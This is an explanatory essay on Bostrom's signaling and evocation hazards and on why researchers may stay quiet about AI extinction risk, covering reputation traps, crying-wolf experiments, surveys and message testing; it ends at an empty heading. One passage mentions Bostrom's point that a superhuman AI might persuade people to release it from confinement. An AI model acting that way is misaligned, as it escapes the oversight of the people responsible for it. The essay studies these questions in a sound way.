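# Bostrom's signaling and evocation hazards and reluctance to discuss AI risk

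## What Bostrom's two hazards are

In *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways knowledge can do harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads. Much of the catalogue concerns dangerous content, such as the design of a weapon, but a signaling hazard comes from what an act or statement suggests about the person behind it. An evocation hazard comes from the way someone presents a subject and the mental states this triggers. Both are possible explanations for reluctance to discuss AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some people who took the possibility seriously kept quiet about it or described it more mildly than they thought it deserved. Most writers on that silence don't use Bostrom's terms.

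Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group at Oxford that opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. In its early years, the gravest dangers to humanity were not yet an established academic subject, as Ough recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), and Bostrom looked for staff willing to work without a settled method. Bostrom wrote the passages on signaling and evocation during that period. They appear in the 2009 draft of *Information Hazards*, and he cut only two adjectives from them for the published paper.

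### The definition and the six modes

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He leaves aside false information because many of its harms are obvious. He also leaves out commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm does not come from anything the listeners learn.

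An information hazard only has to pose a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, in *What are information hazards*, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The group prefers the phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, because otherwise "information hazard" would apply to all of biology. It also notes that people often misuse the term to mean only information that harms whoever learns it. Signaling hazards don't fit that narrower meaning, because the person harmed may be the speaker, who already knew the information.

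Bostrom sorts the hazards first by transfer mode, the form in which information passes from sender to receiver.

| Mode | What creates the risk | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific, detailed facts | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea | A general idea, without the details | The thought that fission could make a bomb |
| Attention | Emphasis on something already known | Public worry about viral attacks, which points an enemy to viruses |
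| Template | A model that others copy | A bad role model |
| Signaling | What an act suggests about the person behind it | Work on a topic that attracts crackpots |
| Evocation | The manner of presentation | A vivid description of an event |

Bostrom then sorts them again by effect. Information can strengthen adversaries, damage social organization and markets, feed irrationality and error, spoil valuable states of mind and activities, disrupt computer systems, or add to the dangers of technological and economic development. The same event can be classified both by mode, which is the route the information takes, and by effect, which is the harm it causes. The pathogen's sequence, for example, travels as data. Bostrom calls the effect an enemy hazard if the worry is that a particular enemy will get the sequence, and a development hazard if the worry is that almost anyone could misuse the technology.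 Several of the concepts that people confuse with signaling and evocation are effects rather than modes.

### Signaling hazard

In social signaling, as Bostrom describes it, a message and the fact that someone sends it matter for what they reveal about the sender. People give alms partly so that their peers will think them generous, and make patriotic remarks partly to show that they are loyal. Actions can signal as well as words can. A scholar's choice of research topic is one such action, so the hazard can arise before she publishes anything.

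Bostrom's main example is a topic that attracts crackpots. Serious academics may avoid it for fear that working on it "signals intellectual flakiness". The philosopher Huw Price echoes this fear in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), where he recalls describing the subjects of a planned Cambridge centre on existential risk as "a bit flakey". Bostrom sees at least two dangers. An individual thinker may suffer undeserved damage to her reputation merely because cranks like the same subject. Society may lose more, because an important area goes unexplored if the ablest researchers and their sponsors protect their reputations by choosing more respectable fields. This can happen even if no one's career has actually suffered, since fear of the damage is enough to keep people away.

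Some able researchers stay in the field but protect themselves by retreating into "hypertrophic formalism and expensive technical apparatus", because crackpots find these hard to imitate. Bostrom complains that they are relatively ineffective ways to study the subject.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper, later gave a fuller account of this retreat without using Bostrom's terms. In Muehlhauser's interview *Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism* (2013), Hanson says that scholars who take up a subject that fascinates the public but that academics mostly avoid must clearly distinguish themselves from everyone else who talks about it. Otherwise they will "look like them" and inherit their reputation. Researchers interested in aliens set themselves apart by using huge radio telescopes and difficult signal processing. Researchers interested in sex put people in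 a room and recorded them by the standard methods of social science, ignoring everything people already reported in ordinary conversation. Academic futurists, according to Hanson, separate themselves from inspirational speakers by refusing to discuss anything for which they lack a data series. That habit would keep them from discussing AI risk, since nobody has a data series on human extinction.

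Expensive equipment can signal seriousness and still be useful, though. A radio telescope, for example, may well be the best available instrument for finding aliens. To show that a signaling hazard has distorted a field, one would have to show that researchers learn less from the respectable method than they would from some disreputable alternative.

When able researchers leave a field, their departure may lead more of them to leave. Bostrom does not say this, but his paper describes a similar process in the market for used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer less for any car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and withdraw them, leaving mostly bad cars. The same could happen with a disreputable topic. Sound scholars leave because outsiders cannot distinguish them from cranks, the share of cranks rises, and outsiders then have more reason to be suspicious.

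### Evocation hazard

Bostrom covers evocation hazards much more briefly than signaling hazards, in two sentences and a definition. He defines an evocation hazard as the risk that the way something is presented will activate undesirable mental states and processes. He writes that the way someone phrases something itself carries information, and that a vivid description of an event can set off psychological processes that "lie dormant when the same event is recounted in dry prose".

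The comparison keeps the event the same and changes only how it is described, which provides a test. If a flat paraphrase of the same facts would do the same harm, the facts cause the harm and there is no evocation hazard. Bostrom does not list the mental states he has in mind or give an example of the harm. Panic, numbness, despair and an inflated sense of how likely something is all seem to qualify, but whether vivid accounts of catastrophe produce them has to be tested by experiment.

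The paper gives better examples elsewhere, although Bostrom classifies them by effect and does not call them evocation hazards. In one, a recovering alcoholic reads a vivid description of a fine wine. The description might tempt him in a way that just learning the wine exists hardly would. A purer example is a Japanese cartoon broadcast in 1997 that showed an explosion with strobe lighting. Ambulances took 685 children to hospital, though mass hysteria may account for some of them. The flashing did the damage, and a still drawing of the same explosion would presumably have been harmless.

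### How true information can mislead

Bostrom restricts the paper to harm from true information, but the scholar in his signaling passage suffers because her colleagues wrongly come to believe she is flaky. On the face of it, her case belongs with the false information he set aside.

Her colleagues learned something true, that she works on this topic. They may also know that the topic attracts crackpots. Suppose that one scholar in twenty is a crackpot in most fields, but one in two is on this topic. A colleague who knows nothing else about her is right to raise his estimate of the probability that she is a crackpot from 5 to 50 percent. If she is not a crackpot, his estimate does her an injustice even though his reasoning is correct.

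Bostrom allows for this pattern elsewhere. He imagines a man, Bob, who believes that a certain scripture is always right but does not know that it commands people to drink sea water. Somebody tells him about the command, and this true information leads to harm because Bob already holds a false belief about the scripture. Unlike Bob, the scholar's colleagues may hold an accurate background belief, but they lack knowledge of her.

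Bostrom's wording is a little loose. He defines signaling hazard in terms of information about "some hidden quality of the sender", but a sound scholar has no hidden flakiness to reveal. The definition fits her only if "information" includes misleading evidence. It is simpler to say that the true information is what she works on, and that the harm comes from what people infer from it.

This reading is useful for discussing AI risk, where people disagree about whether the danger is real. A researcher who warns of the danger runs a signaling hazard even if her warning is wrong, because it is still true that she gave it. Evocation hazards depend more on whether the message is true. If a gripping story frightens readers and leaves them believing that something impossible could happen, the harm comes from false information, which falls outside Bostrom's subject.

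### One scenario, several hazards

Suppose a computer scientist publishes a scenario in which an AI system kills everyone on Earth. She tells it hour by hour and follows one family to the end. We assume here that this scenario could happen.

Suppose a researcher publishes a story about a family in an AI catastrophe. The story poses a signaling hazard if a hiring committee might turn her down because its members associate doomsday stories with cranks, an association they could make from the title alone. It poses an evocation hazard if it might keep a reader awake thinking about the family, even though the bare sentence "AI could cause human extinction" had never troubled him.

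The two hazards can arise from the same paragraph, because style is also evidence about an author. Colleagues may accept a scientist's subject but take her description of a family's last hours as a sign that she craves publicity. This makes it harder to tell why a scientist has toned down a warning, since the text would look the same whether she wanted to protect her readers' state of mind or her own standing.

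Her scenario could do other kinds of harm. If it shows a malicious reader that an already published method of attack is worth trying, she has created an attention hazard. If younger researchers admire her and start writing lurid stories instead of careful analysis, she has created a template hazard by giving them a bad model to copy. Bostrom's example of imitation is the wave of suicides among young men that followed Goethe's 1774 novel about Werther.

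Psychological reaction hazard, which is easy to mistake for evocation hazard, is the risk that information will make the person who receives it sad, disappointed or otherwise psychologically worse off. Bostrom classes it as an effect. His example is a dying mother who may receive a letter saying that her son has been killed, which would hurt her however it was worded. Similarly, a reader who would despair on learning that extinction is possible, however drily a scientist said it, faces a psychological reaction hazard without evocation. If only a vivid description causes the despair, both labels apply.

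Bostrom uses "embarrassment hazard" for the distress or loss of reputation that follows when embarrassing facts about someone come out, and he notes that it often takes the form of a signaling hazard. The scientist would face an embarrassment hazard if a reporter found that she had copied her plot from a film, because she would have something to be ashamed of. The hiring committee knew of no such fact. Under this heading Bostrom also cites his only evidence that such fears stifle discussion, a study of the committee that sets American interest rates. The study found signs that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts of their meetings would become public.

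### What Bostrom left open

Bostrom's passage on signaling hazard does not name AI or any other topic. Later in the paper, he discusses AI as a danger in its own right, writing that a machine with general powers of reasoning beyond those of humans would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a machine might persuade people to release it from confinement and act for it. This discussion does not concern the reputation of people who study AI. Bostrom also considers whether thinking about existential risk could do more harm than good, but his worry is that sharing a good idea might help to bring about a disaster. Using signaling hazard to explain silence about AI risk is a natural extension of the paper to a case that Bostrom did not discuss in it.

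Bostrom aimed to map concepts. He did not try to establish how common or serious the hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. The paper makes it plausible that reputation could drive able people from a field, but he does not estimate how often that happens.

Bostrom is tentative about what to do. He thinks the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms and ignorance has its own dangers. People can also put less effort into finding and spreading certain kinds of information. He is wary of outright suppression, which has often served special interests and can draw attention to what it was meant to hide.

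Bostrom suggests supplying more information when the danger comes from having only part of it. He does not apply this to signaling, but it suits the scholar with the disreputable topic, whose colleagues know what she studies but not enough about how well she does it. For distraction and some kinds of bias, he recommends choosing the format and context carefully. This is also the obvious remedy for evocation, although he does not list it for that hazard.

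The strongest consideration against keeping quiet is itself an information hazard. Some social norms survive only because people expect one another to follow them, and a norm hazard is the risk that information will change those expectations for the worse. In a society with little corruption, it is in people's interest to be honest as long as they believe that others are honest. Bostrom argues that norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting may be fragile in this way, and that convenient exceptions could weaken them. He calls this perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, but declines to say whether such a commitment is the right policy. A researcher who understates a danger to protect her reputation or keep her readers calm would be making one of these exceptions.

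## Whether fear for reputation explains silence about AI risk

Huw Price thought that concern for reputation was keeping researchers away from catastrophic risks. In spring 2012, he began planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that when he remarked that some of the centre's topics seemed flaky, Rees agreed and said that this was why the project mattered. The founders wanted the centre to act as a "reputational counterweight" by lending the good name of Cambridge and of their supporters to neglected risks, and so to help settle which ones deserved attention.

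Price's remark was about the centre's topics in general, not AI in particular. But in 2017 the centre held a workshop whose speakers included several "mavericks", researchers who felt their subject had caused them this kind of trouble. AI risk was one of the subjects, along with nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion.

### The reputation trap

Price's main example was cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at around room temperature. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and the subject became a byword for bad science. Price says it fell into a reputation trap, meaning that anyone who takes it seriously loses standing too. Fear of this keeps other scientists away from the subject, and those who do take it seriously can't argue their way back to respectability because their colleagues discount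 their evidence.

A bet that Price made in 2011 shows how much reputation can affect whether people believe a claim. He and a physicist friend compared two improbable claims: that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and that an Italian engineer had built a cold fusion reactor. The friend agreed that physics gave stronger reasons to doubt the neutrino claim, but still thought it the better bet because respectable scientists had reported it and the engineer had a chequered past. A badly tightened optical lead turned out to have caused the neutrino result.

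Judging by reputation is often sensible, and the centre's founders conceded in a funding application that most fringe proposals never succeed. But they worried that, although science usually sorts good ideas from bad ones eventually, it may do so too late when the risk is extreme.

What Price calls a reputation trap is a severe form of Bostrom's signaling hazard. Even someone who has reached no conclusion and is only keeping an open mind comes under suspicion. That also makes the trap hard to detect, because a scientist who wants to know whether her colleagues dismissed a field too quickly has to look into it, which exposes her to the same suspicion.

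### Why avoidance feeds itself

As in the market for used cars, each sound scholar who leaves a disreputable topic gives the remaining sound scholars more reason to leave. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 academics, 20 are crackpots. If half of the crackpots and 1 percent of the others take up a topic, about 20 people will work on it, and 10 of them will be crackpots.

| Situation | Crackpots on the topic | Serious academics on the topic | Crackpot share |
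|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |
| Half the serious academics leave | 10 | about 5 | 67% |
| 5% of serious academics work on it | 10 | 49 | 17% |

Suppose that serious academics will tolerate a topic as long as crackpots make up less than 40 percent of the people working on it. At the start, the share is too high for them, so they want to leave, and leaving raises it further. In the third row, the share is below 40 percent, and the same academics are content to stay. Both situations sustain themselves, but the gap between them is small, since adding six serious academics at the start would lower the share to 38 percent.

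The six would be hard to find, because strangers would think the first to join were as likely as not to be crackpots. People whose colleagues already know them well would risk the least. Nobody would have concluded that Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, was a crank because he worried about extinction. Eminent recruits like him could therefore serve as the counterweight, but this fails if outsiders treat them as exceptions and go on suspecting everyone else, or if the new respectability attracts crackpots as fast as it attracts serious people.

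### What AI researchers have reported

Some testimony indicates that AI researchers felt this pressure. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried." Clune describes people who were already worried and hid it, as the reputational explanation requires. But the quotation is second-hand, comes from a group with an interest in the claim, and gives no example of anyone who lost a job or a grant.

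Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar claim in 2023. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he said that far more people in the field were worried than the "handful of doomers" many imagined, and that many of them discussed their concerns only in private. He called his organisation's public statement on extinction risk a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

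Not all AI researchers were silent. Krakovna (2015) describes a list, compiled by the blogger Scott Alexander, of prominent AI researchers who had spoken publicly about extreme risk or a coming leap in machine intelligence. Alexander deliberately included only prominent researchers, so the list is not evidence that only eminent people could speak safely.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger gives a fuller account in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023). Before 2012, he knew the arguments for worrying but assumed that researchers had good reasons to reject them. After ten years in the field, he thinks they dismissed the risks mainly for "cultural and historical" reasons, starting with the cycles of hype that had already disappointed people by 2012. His early assumption suggests that silence can spread without fear. He took his colleagues' calm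 as evidence of safety, and some of them may have been calm because they assumed the same about everyone else.

Krueger had already written about the problem with the mathematician Andrew Critch in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and they suggest four causes. The only one that clearly concerns reputation is that the idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put off some academics. They also suggest that the problem involves too many people for a single researcher to take on, and that computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do. Finally, most of the relevant research also bears on smaller problems, and researchers tended to explain it with those to be concrete. A paper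 written that way would look toned down even if the researchers had only picked the clearer example.

Later in ARCHES, Critch and Krueger describe four ways in which discussion of AI risk could break down. Too many unreasonable alarms could discredit it, political parties could take sides on it, people could associate it with science fiction and stop taking it seriously, or researchers could fear spreading information hazards. They cite Bostrom only for the last of these, by which they mean information whose content is too dangerous to share. Their passages on alarmism and science fiction are much closer to his signaling hazard. All four are scenarios rather than findings. Critch and Krueger come closer to a real case with climate science, where other scholars have argued that scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

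### The fear of crying wolf

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested a related fear experimentally. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, they examined whether people hold back warnings about unlikely disasters because they expect to be blamed if nothing happens.

In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance that a devastating virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Half would warn under their own names and half anonymously, and both groups were assured that decision-makers would listen. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90. Fear of exposure made a difference, but even the named group was, on average, slightly more inclined to warn than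 not.

Another study varied a storm's probability and death toll while keeping the expected number of deaths at about a million. Participants planned to warn of a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. Someone who warns of an unlikely disaster will probably look wrong, because the disaster will probably not happen.

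Study 4 is the most relevant to this question. Caviola and colleagues asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about two risks from AI. One was unlikely but severe, the other was likely but moderate, and both were equally important to prepare for. Respondents worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely but severe risk, with an average rating of 3.56, compared with 2.96 for the other.

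Their worry seems to be justified. In a further study, judges and lawyers thought a warning less justifiable if the danger did not materialise, even though the outcome is little evidence of whether the warner was right to speak. This outcome bias, as psychologists call it, is especially lopsided for human extinction, because nobody would be left to credit the warner if the disaster happened, and her warning would look like a false alarm if precautions prevented it.

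People were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster once others had done so, since they would share any blame. In a simulation, this was enough to start a cascade. Those who thought the danger most likely, or who minded criticism least, spoke first, which reduced the blame the next person would face. Respected entrants have a similar effect in the crackpot example, but they do it by making the field's members more reputable rather than by dividing blame.

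When a danger failed to materialise, participants also trusted the warner more and blamed her less if she had said how likely she thought it was. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had earlier found that people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that came with a probability, as described in Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out, however, that a person who only ever gives low probabilities can raise any number of alarms and never be clearly wrong. It proposes keeping score of many predictions. No one can do this with extinctions, but a warner could be scored on forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year.

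These experiments support the idea that concern for reputation discourages warnings, but they apply only loosely to the silence about AI risk. Study 4 measured how much researchers worried about criticism in an imagined case, not whether any of them had kept quiet. It also came after the public warnings of 2023, so it can't show how researchers felt when the topic was at its most disreputable.

Fear of blame also differs somewhat from the fear that Bostrom and Price describe. A scholar who looks like a crackpot because of her choice of topic suffers the harm to her reputation immediately, and would suffer it even if she concluded that the danger was small. The participants in *Crying wolf* expected to be blamed later, for a warning that came to nothing. This is a signaling hazard if people take the false alarm as a sign of poor judgement, but not if they simply resent the wasted $10 billion,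 because they are then blaming the person who gave the warning for what she did without inferring anything about her character.

In a discussion among AI researchers published by AIhub (2023), one participant suggested that some of those who kept the public worried about extinction stood to gain from it, by holding off regulation or keeping interest in their own way of thinking alive. A researcher who fears that accusation has a reputational reason to stay silent, separate from any fear of being associated with cranks.

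### Other reasons for silence

If researchers thought the danger negligible, they had no worry to hide, and their silence needs no special explanation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* defends the view that the danger is negligible. It argues that a rogue AI could cause extinction only if several dubious assumptions about intelligence, technology and society held, that it would run into physical limits, and that researchers would have many chances to intervene. Some sceptics also spoke publicly. ABC News reported in 2023 that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Doubt was even easier in earlier years, when Krueger himself did not expect to live to see human-level AI.

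Surveys suggest that most researchers saw some danger. In a 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger cite, the median researcher thought that machines able to do every task better than people would carry a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks. In a later survey, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Yet in 2020 the technical literature barely mentioned the subject. Fear for reputation would produce this kind of gap between what researchers say in surveys and what they publish.

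The gap could have other causes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the later survey because he thought its questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate the field's concern. A researcher can also believe there is a 5 percent risk but find other problems more pressing. Karanam, of University College London, reports that her team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what kept them up at night and heard "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. The computer scientist Kristian Kersting told Fortune (2025) that he could understand the fears but was far more concerned about discrimination by systems already in use. In the same report, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested that academics and company leaders may disagree because people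 with different expectations of AI choose different careers.

Price (2023) thinks much of this indifference rests on a mistake. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and he complains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. By his rule, a 5 percent chance of extinction is far too high to ignore. But his argument shows only that researchers should have spoken up. Fear for their reputations doesn't explain the silence of those who stayed quiet because they reasoned badly about small probabilities.

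Other researchers may have thought the danger possible but not a fit subject for science. They had no data on it and no system to test, and earlier predictions about AI had repeatedly failed. Refusing to speculate in such conditions is a good habit, and a scientist can do so without worrying about her reputation. But computer scientists were not consistent about it. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 appeal from within the profession, which criticized researchers for habitually promoting the benefits they expected from their work and passing over the harms. Those benefits were also guesses about the future, though predicting that a new method will help doctors is less of a leap than predicting extinction.

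Some people may have avoided thinking about the risk at all. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that it is hard on the ego to accept that one's life's work might be very dangerous, and that he probably "didn't want to think too much about it". Someone who has avoided the thought in this way would not report the worry even in an anonymous survey.

Employers could also impose silence. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another of those pioneers, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. A confidentiality agreement, or a promise not to criticise a former employer, could silence a researcher even if her colleagues would admire her for speaking. This explanation works best for people inside companies and poorly for tenured professors. Hinton's case is mixed, because he had also recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason,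 so he may have had no warning to give for most of his career.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different things about the same researcher.

| Reason for silence | Her confidential estimate of the risk | If she can speak anonymously | If she leaves her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for reputation | Higher than her public statements suggest | She says more | Little changes |
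| Doubt about the risk | Low | Little changes | Little changes |
| Dislike of speculation | High, low or withheld | Little changes | Little changes |
| Employer or contract | Higher than her public statements suggest | She says more | She says more, unless a contract still binds her |

Anonymity protects researchers from both colleagues and employers, so it alone can't show which they fear. An experiment could separate the two by asking researchers for confidential estimates of AI risk and then inviting them to endorse a warning, with their names shown to other academics, to their employers or to nobody. If they held back mainly when academics would see their names, the cause would be fear for their professional reputation. To check whether they disliked speculation in general, the experimenters could also offer an equally speculative statement about AI's benefits and see whether the same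 people refused to endorse it.

A second experiment could tell a random half of the participants how many eminent colleagues take the risk seriously. If those participants became more willing to sign a warning but their own risk estimates stayed the same, the information would have made the topic feel safer to discuss. If their estimates also rose, some of them had probably taken their colleagues' silence as a sign that the risk was low, as Krueger once did.

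Researchers could test whether the penalty is real by sending hiring committees matched applications that differ only in whether one paper concerns AI risk or some equally technical subject. A lower success rate for the AI risk applications would show that committees penalize the topic itself, before any warning has had time to prove false. A null result would not rule out fear, since people can be afraid of a penalty that no longer exists.

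A rougher test is whether researchers spoke more openly as the topic became more public and the stigma faded. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. If researchers did become more open, that would fit the reputational explanation. But AI was improving quickly over the same years, which gave sincere doubters good reason to change their minds. Distinguishing the two explanations would require confidential estimates from the same researchers before and after the stigma faded, and a record of what they were saying in public at the time.

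## Whether vivid accounts of AI risk do harm

Some researchers may tone down a warning to protect their readers rather than their own reputations. A gripping account of extinction would be an evocation hazard in Bostrom's sense if it frightened people without informing them any better than a plain one. Critics of doomsday rhetoric often object on similar grounds, though generally without using his term. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price).

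### The harms people fear

"Fearmongering" could refer to several different harms. A reader may become too distressed to sleep. She may deny the danger to escape the distress, or accept it and conclude that nobody can do anything about it. Panic could push governments into passing hasty laws, and a few frightened people might turn to violence. Other readers may feel nothing because they think of the subject as science fiction.

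Vivid accounts of AI risk could lead readers to take the danger too seriously and panic, or to dismiss it as a film plot. Because these reactions are opposites, evidence of one can count against the other. If a story made readers more worried, that would be a reason to doubt that it causes denial, but it would not rule out panic.

Some fear of a real danger is useful, so people who complain of panic are partly making a claim about how large the danger is. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that scare tactics push policymakers towards strict rules that would stifle useful inventions. They object to talk of the end times, to allusions to *The Terminator* and to a 2023 *Time* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". But strict rules may be a reasonable response if the risk of extinction is 5 percent, and would be a mistake if it is negligible,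 however calmly someone argued for them.

### How extinction comes to sound like fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought talk of extinction could make people too calm. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the finding that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction would include the deaths of one's family, friends and fellow citizens. Yet people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris, or by a child's cancer diagnosis, discuss extinction with perfect calm.

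Yudkowsky's explanation is that very large catastrophes "trigger a different mode of thinking". People associate the phrase "end of the world" with myths, novels and films, so when they hear it they apply the standards they use for stories. Deaths stop seeming bad, detailed predictions no longer seem to require expertise, and a happy or sad ending becomes a matter of taste. Yudkowsky had heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He called all this an anecdotal observation and said there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

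Yudkowsky's argument resembles Bostrom's account of evocation, since in both, the same event affects people differently depending on how it is described. But the harm he describes comes from a short, abstract phrase rather than a vivid description. If Yudkowsky is right, dry prose can also be hazardous, and a writer could reduce the hazard by describing the people who would die.

However, a scenario becomes less likely with every detail added to it. Yudkowsky admits that he once made up overly detailed scenarios without realising this. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only a 33 percent chance of coming true. Readers are therefore mistaken if they find a scenario more convincing because it is so specific.

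One complaint is that films have already led people to picture AI risk as killer robots. The experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI and for distracting the public from what the technology can currently do. One said that writers on superintelligence can "paint some very vivid pictures", which makes the topic easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, grant that films help audiences imagine a loss of control, but worry that heroes and killer robots make an AI takeover seem like a story about supervillains rather than a policy problem.

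People often associate AI risk with fiction. When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced experiments on AI risk in 2025, she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected to the phrase. But the association doesn't show that robot imagery causes people to dismiss the danger. They might find it far-fetched anyway and compare it to a film to express that. Yudkowsky adds that calling a scenario apocalyptic is literary criticism, which doesn't show how probable the scenario is.

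### The case for restraint

Trippenbach and colleagues make a fuller case for talking less about extinction. They work in campaigning, communications and policy at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe the danger is real and want a public movement to press governments to regulate AI, but they think warnings of extinction are a poor way to build one.

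One reason is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people respond by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the public to notice a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

People also have a poor intuition for exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, and ends up owing about 18 quintillion grains. A forecast in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace may feel unrealistic for the same reason. Finally, people engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

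These are obstacles to persuasion, but none of them clearly depends on vivid presentation. A dry sentence about extinction also reminds readers of death, and a month-by-month story may make exponential growth easier to grasp than a graph does. If anything, the lack of personal reference points is a reason to write about people whom readers can recognise. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and attribute its success to the audience's knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these psychological theories apply to AI.

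The theory about death has fared badly in large tests. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) report that 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants in total, tried to repeat a 1994 experiment. In the original, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with the original researchers, and the others designed their own. Neither group reproduced the effect. A reanalysis, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), concluded that the data were evidence against the effect, a stronger result than failing to find it. Klein and colleagues, who collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, caution that the effect could still be real, perhaps only in certain political climates.

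Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, assessed between 643 and 825 studies of death reminders, depending on the analysis. According to Replication Index's summary, *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a simple average of the results shows a robust effect, but there is clear evidence that researchers selectively reported results that supported terror management theory. The narrower claim that death reminders make thoughts of death come to mind more readily held up in Rife's *Registered Replication Report* (2025), which covers 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. That result doesn't show that people who are thinking about death will reject a warning.

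### The test in which extinction came last

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

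Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because the method ranks messages, some theme had to come last. Respondents found extinction less compelling than jobs, but they may still have found it somewhat compelling. The survey had no comparison group that saw no messages, and it did not measure distress or fatalism, so it could not show that the extinction messages did harm. With only three messages per theme, the averages depend heavily on wording. One message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health. Without it, respondents picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often.

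Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that few people searched online for "AI extinction" between 2021 and September 2025, even after prominent public warnings. Searches about AI and suicide rose much more after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old. They concede that search data are volatile and don't reliably predict lasting political activity. Interest in extinction also seems to have grown since then, as Axios described the debate reaching millions of people in September 2026.

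### What frightening messages do

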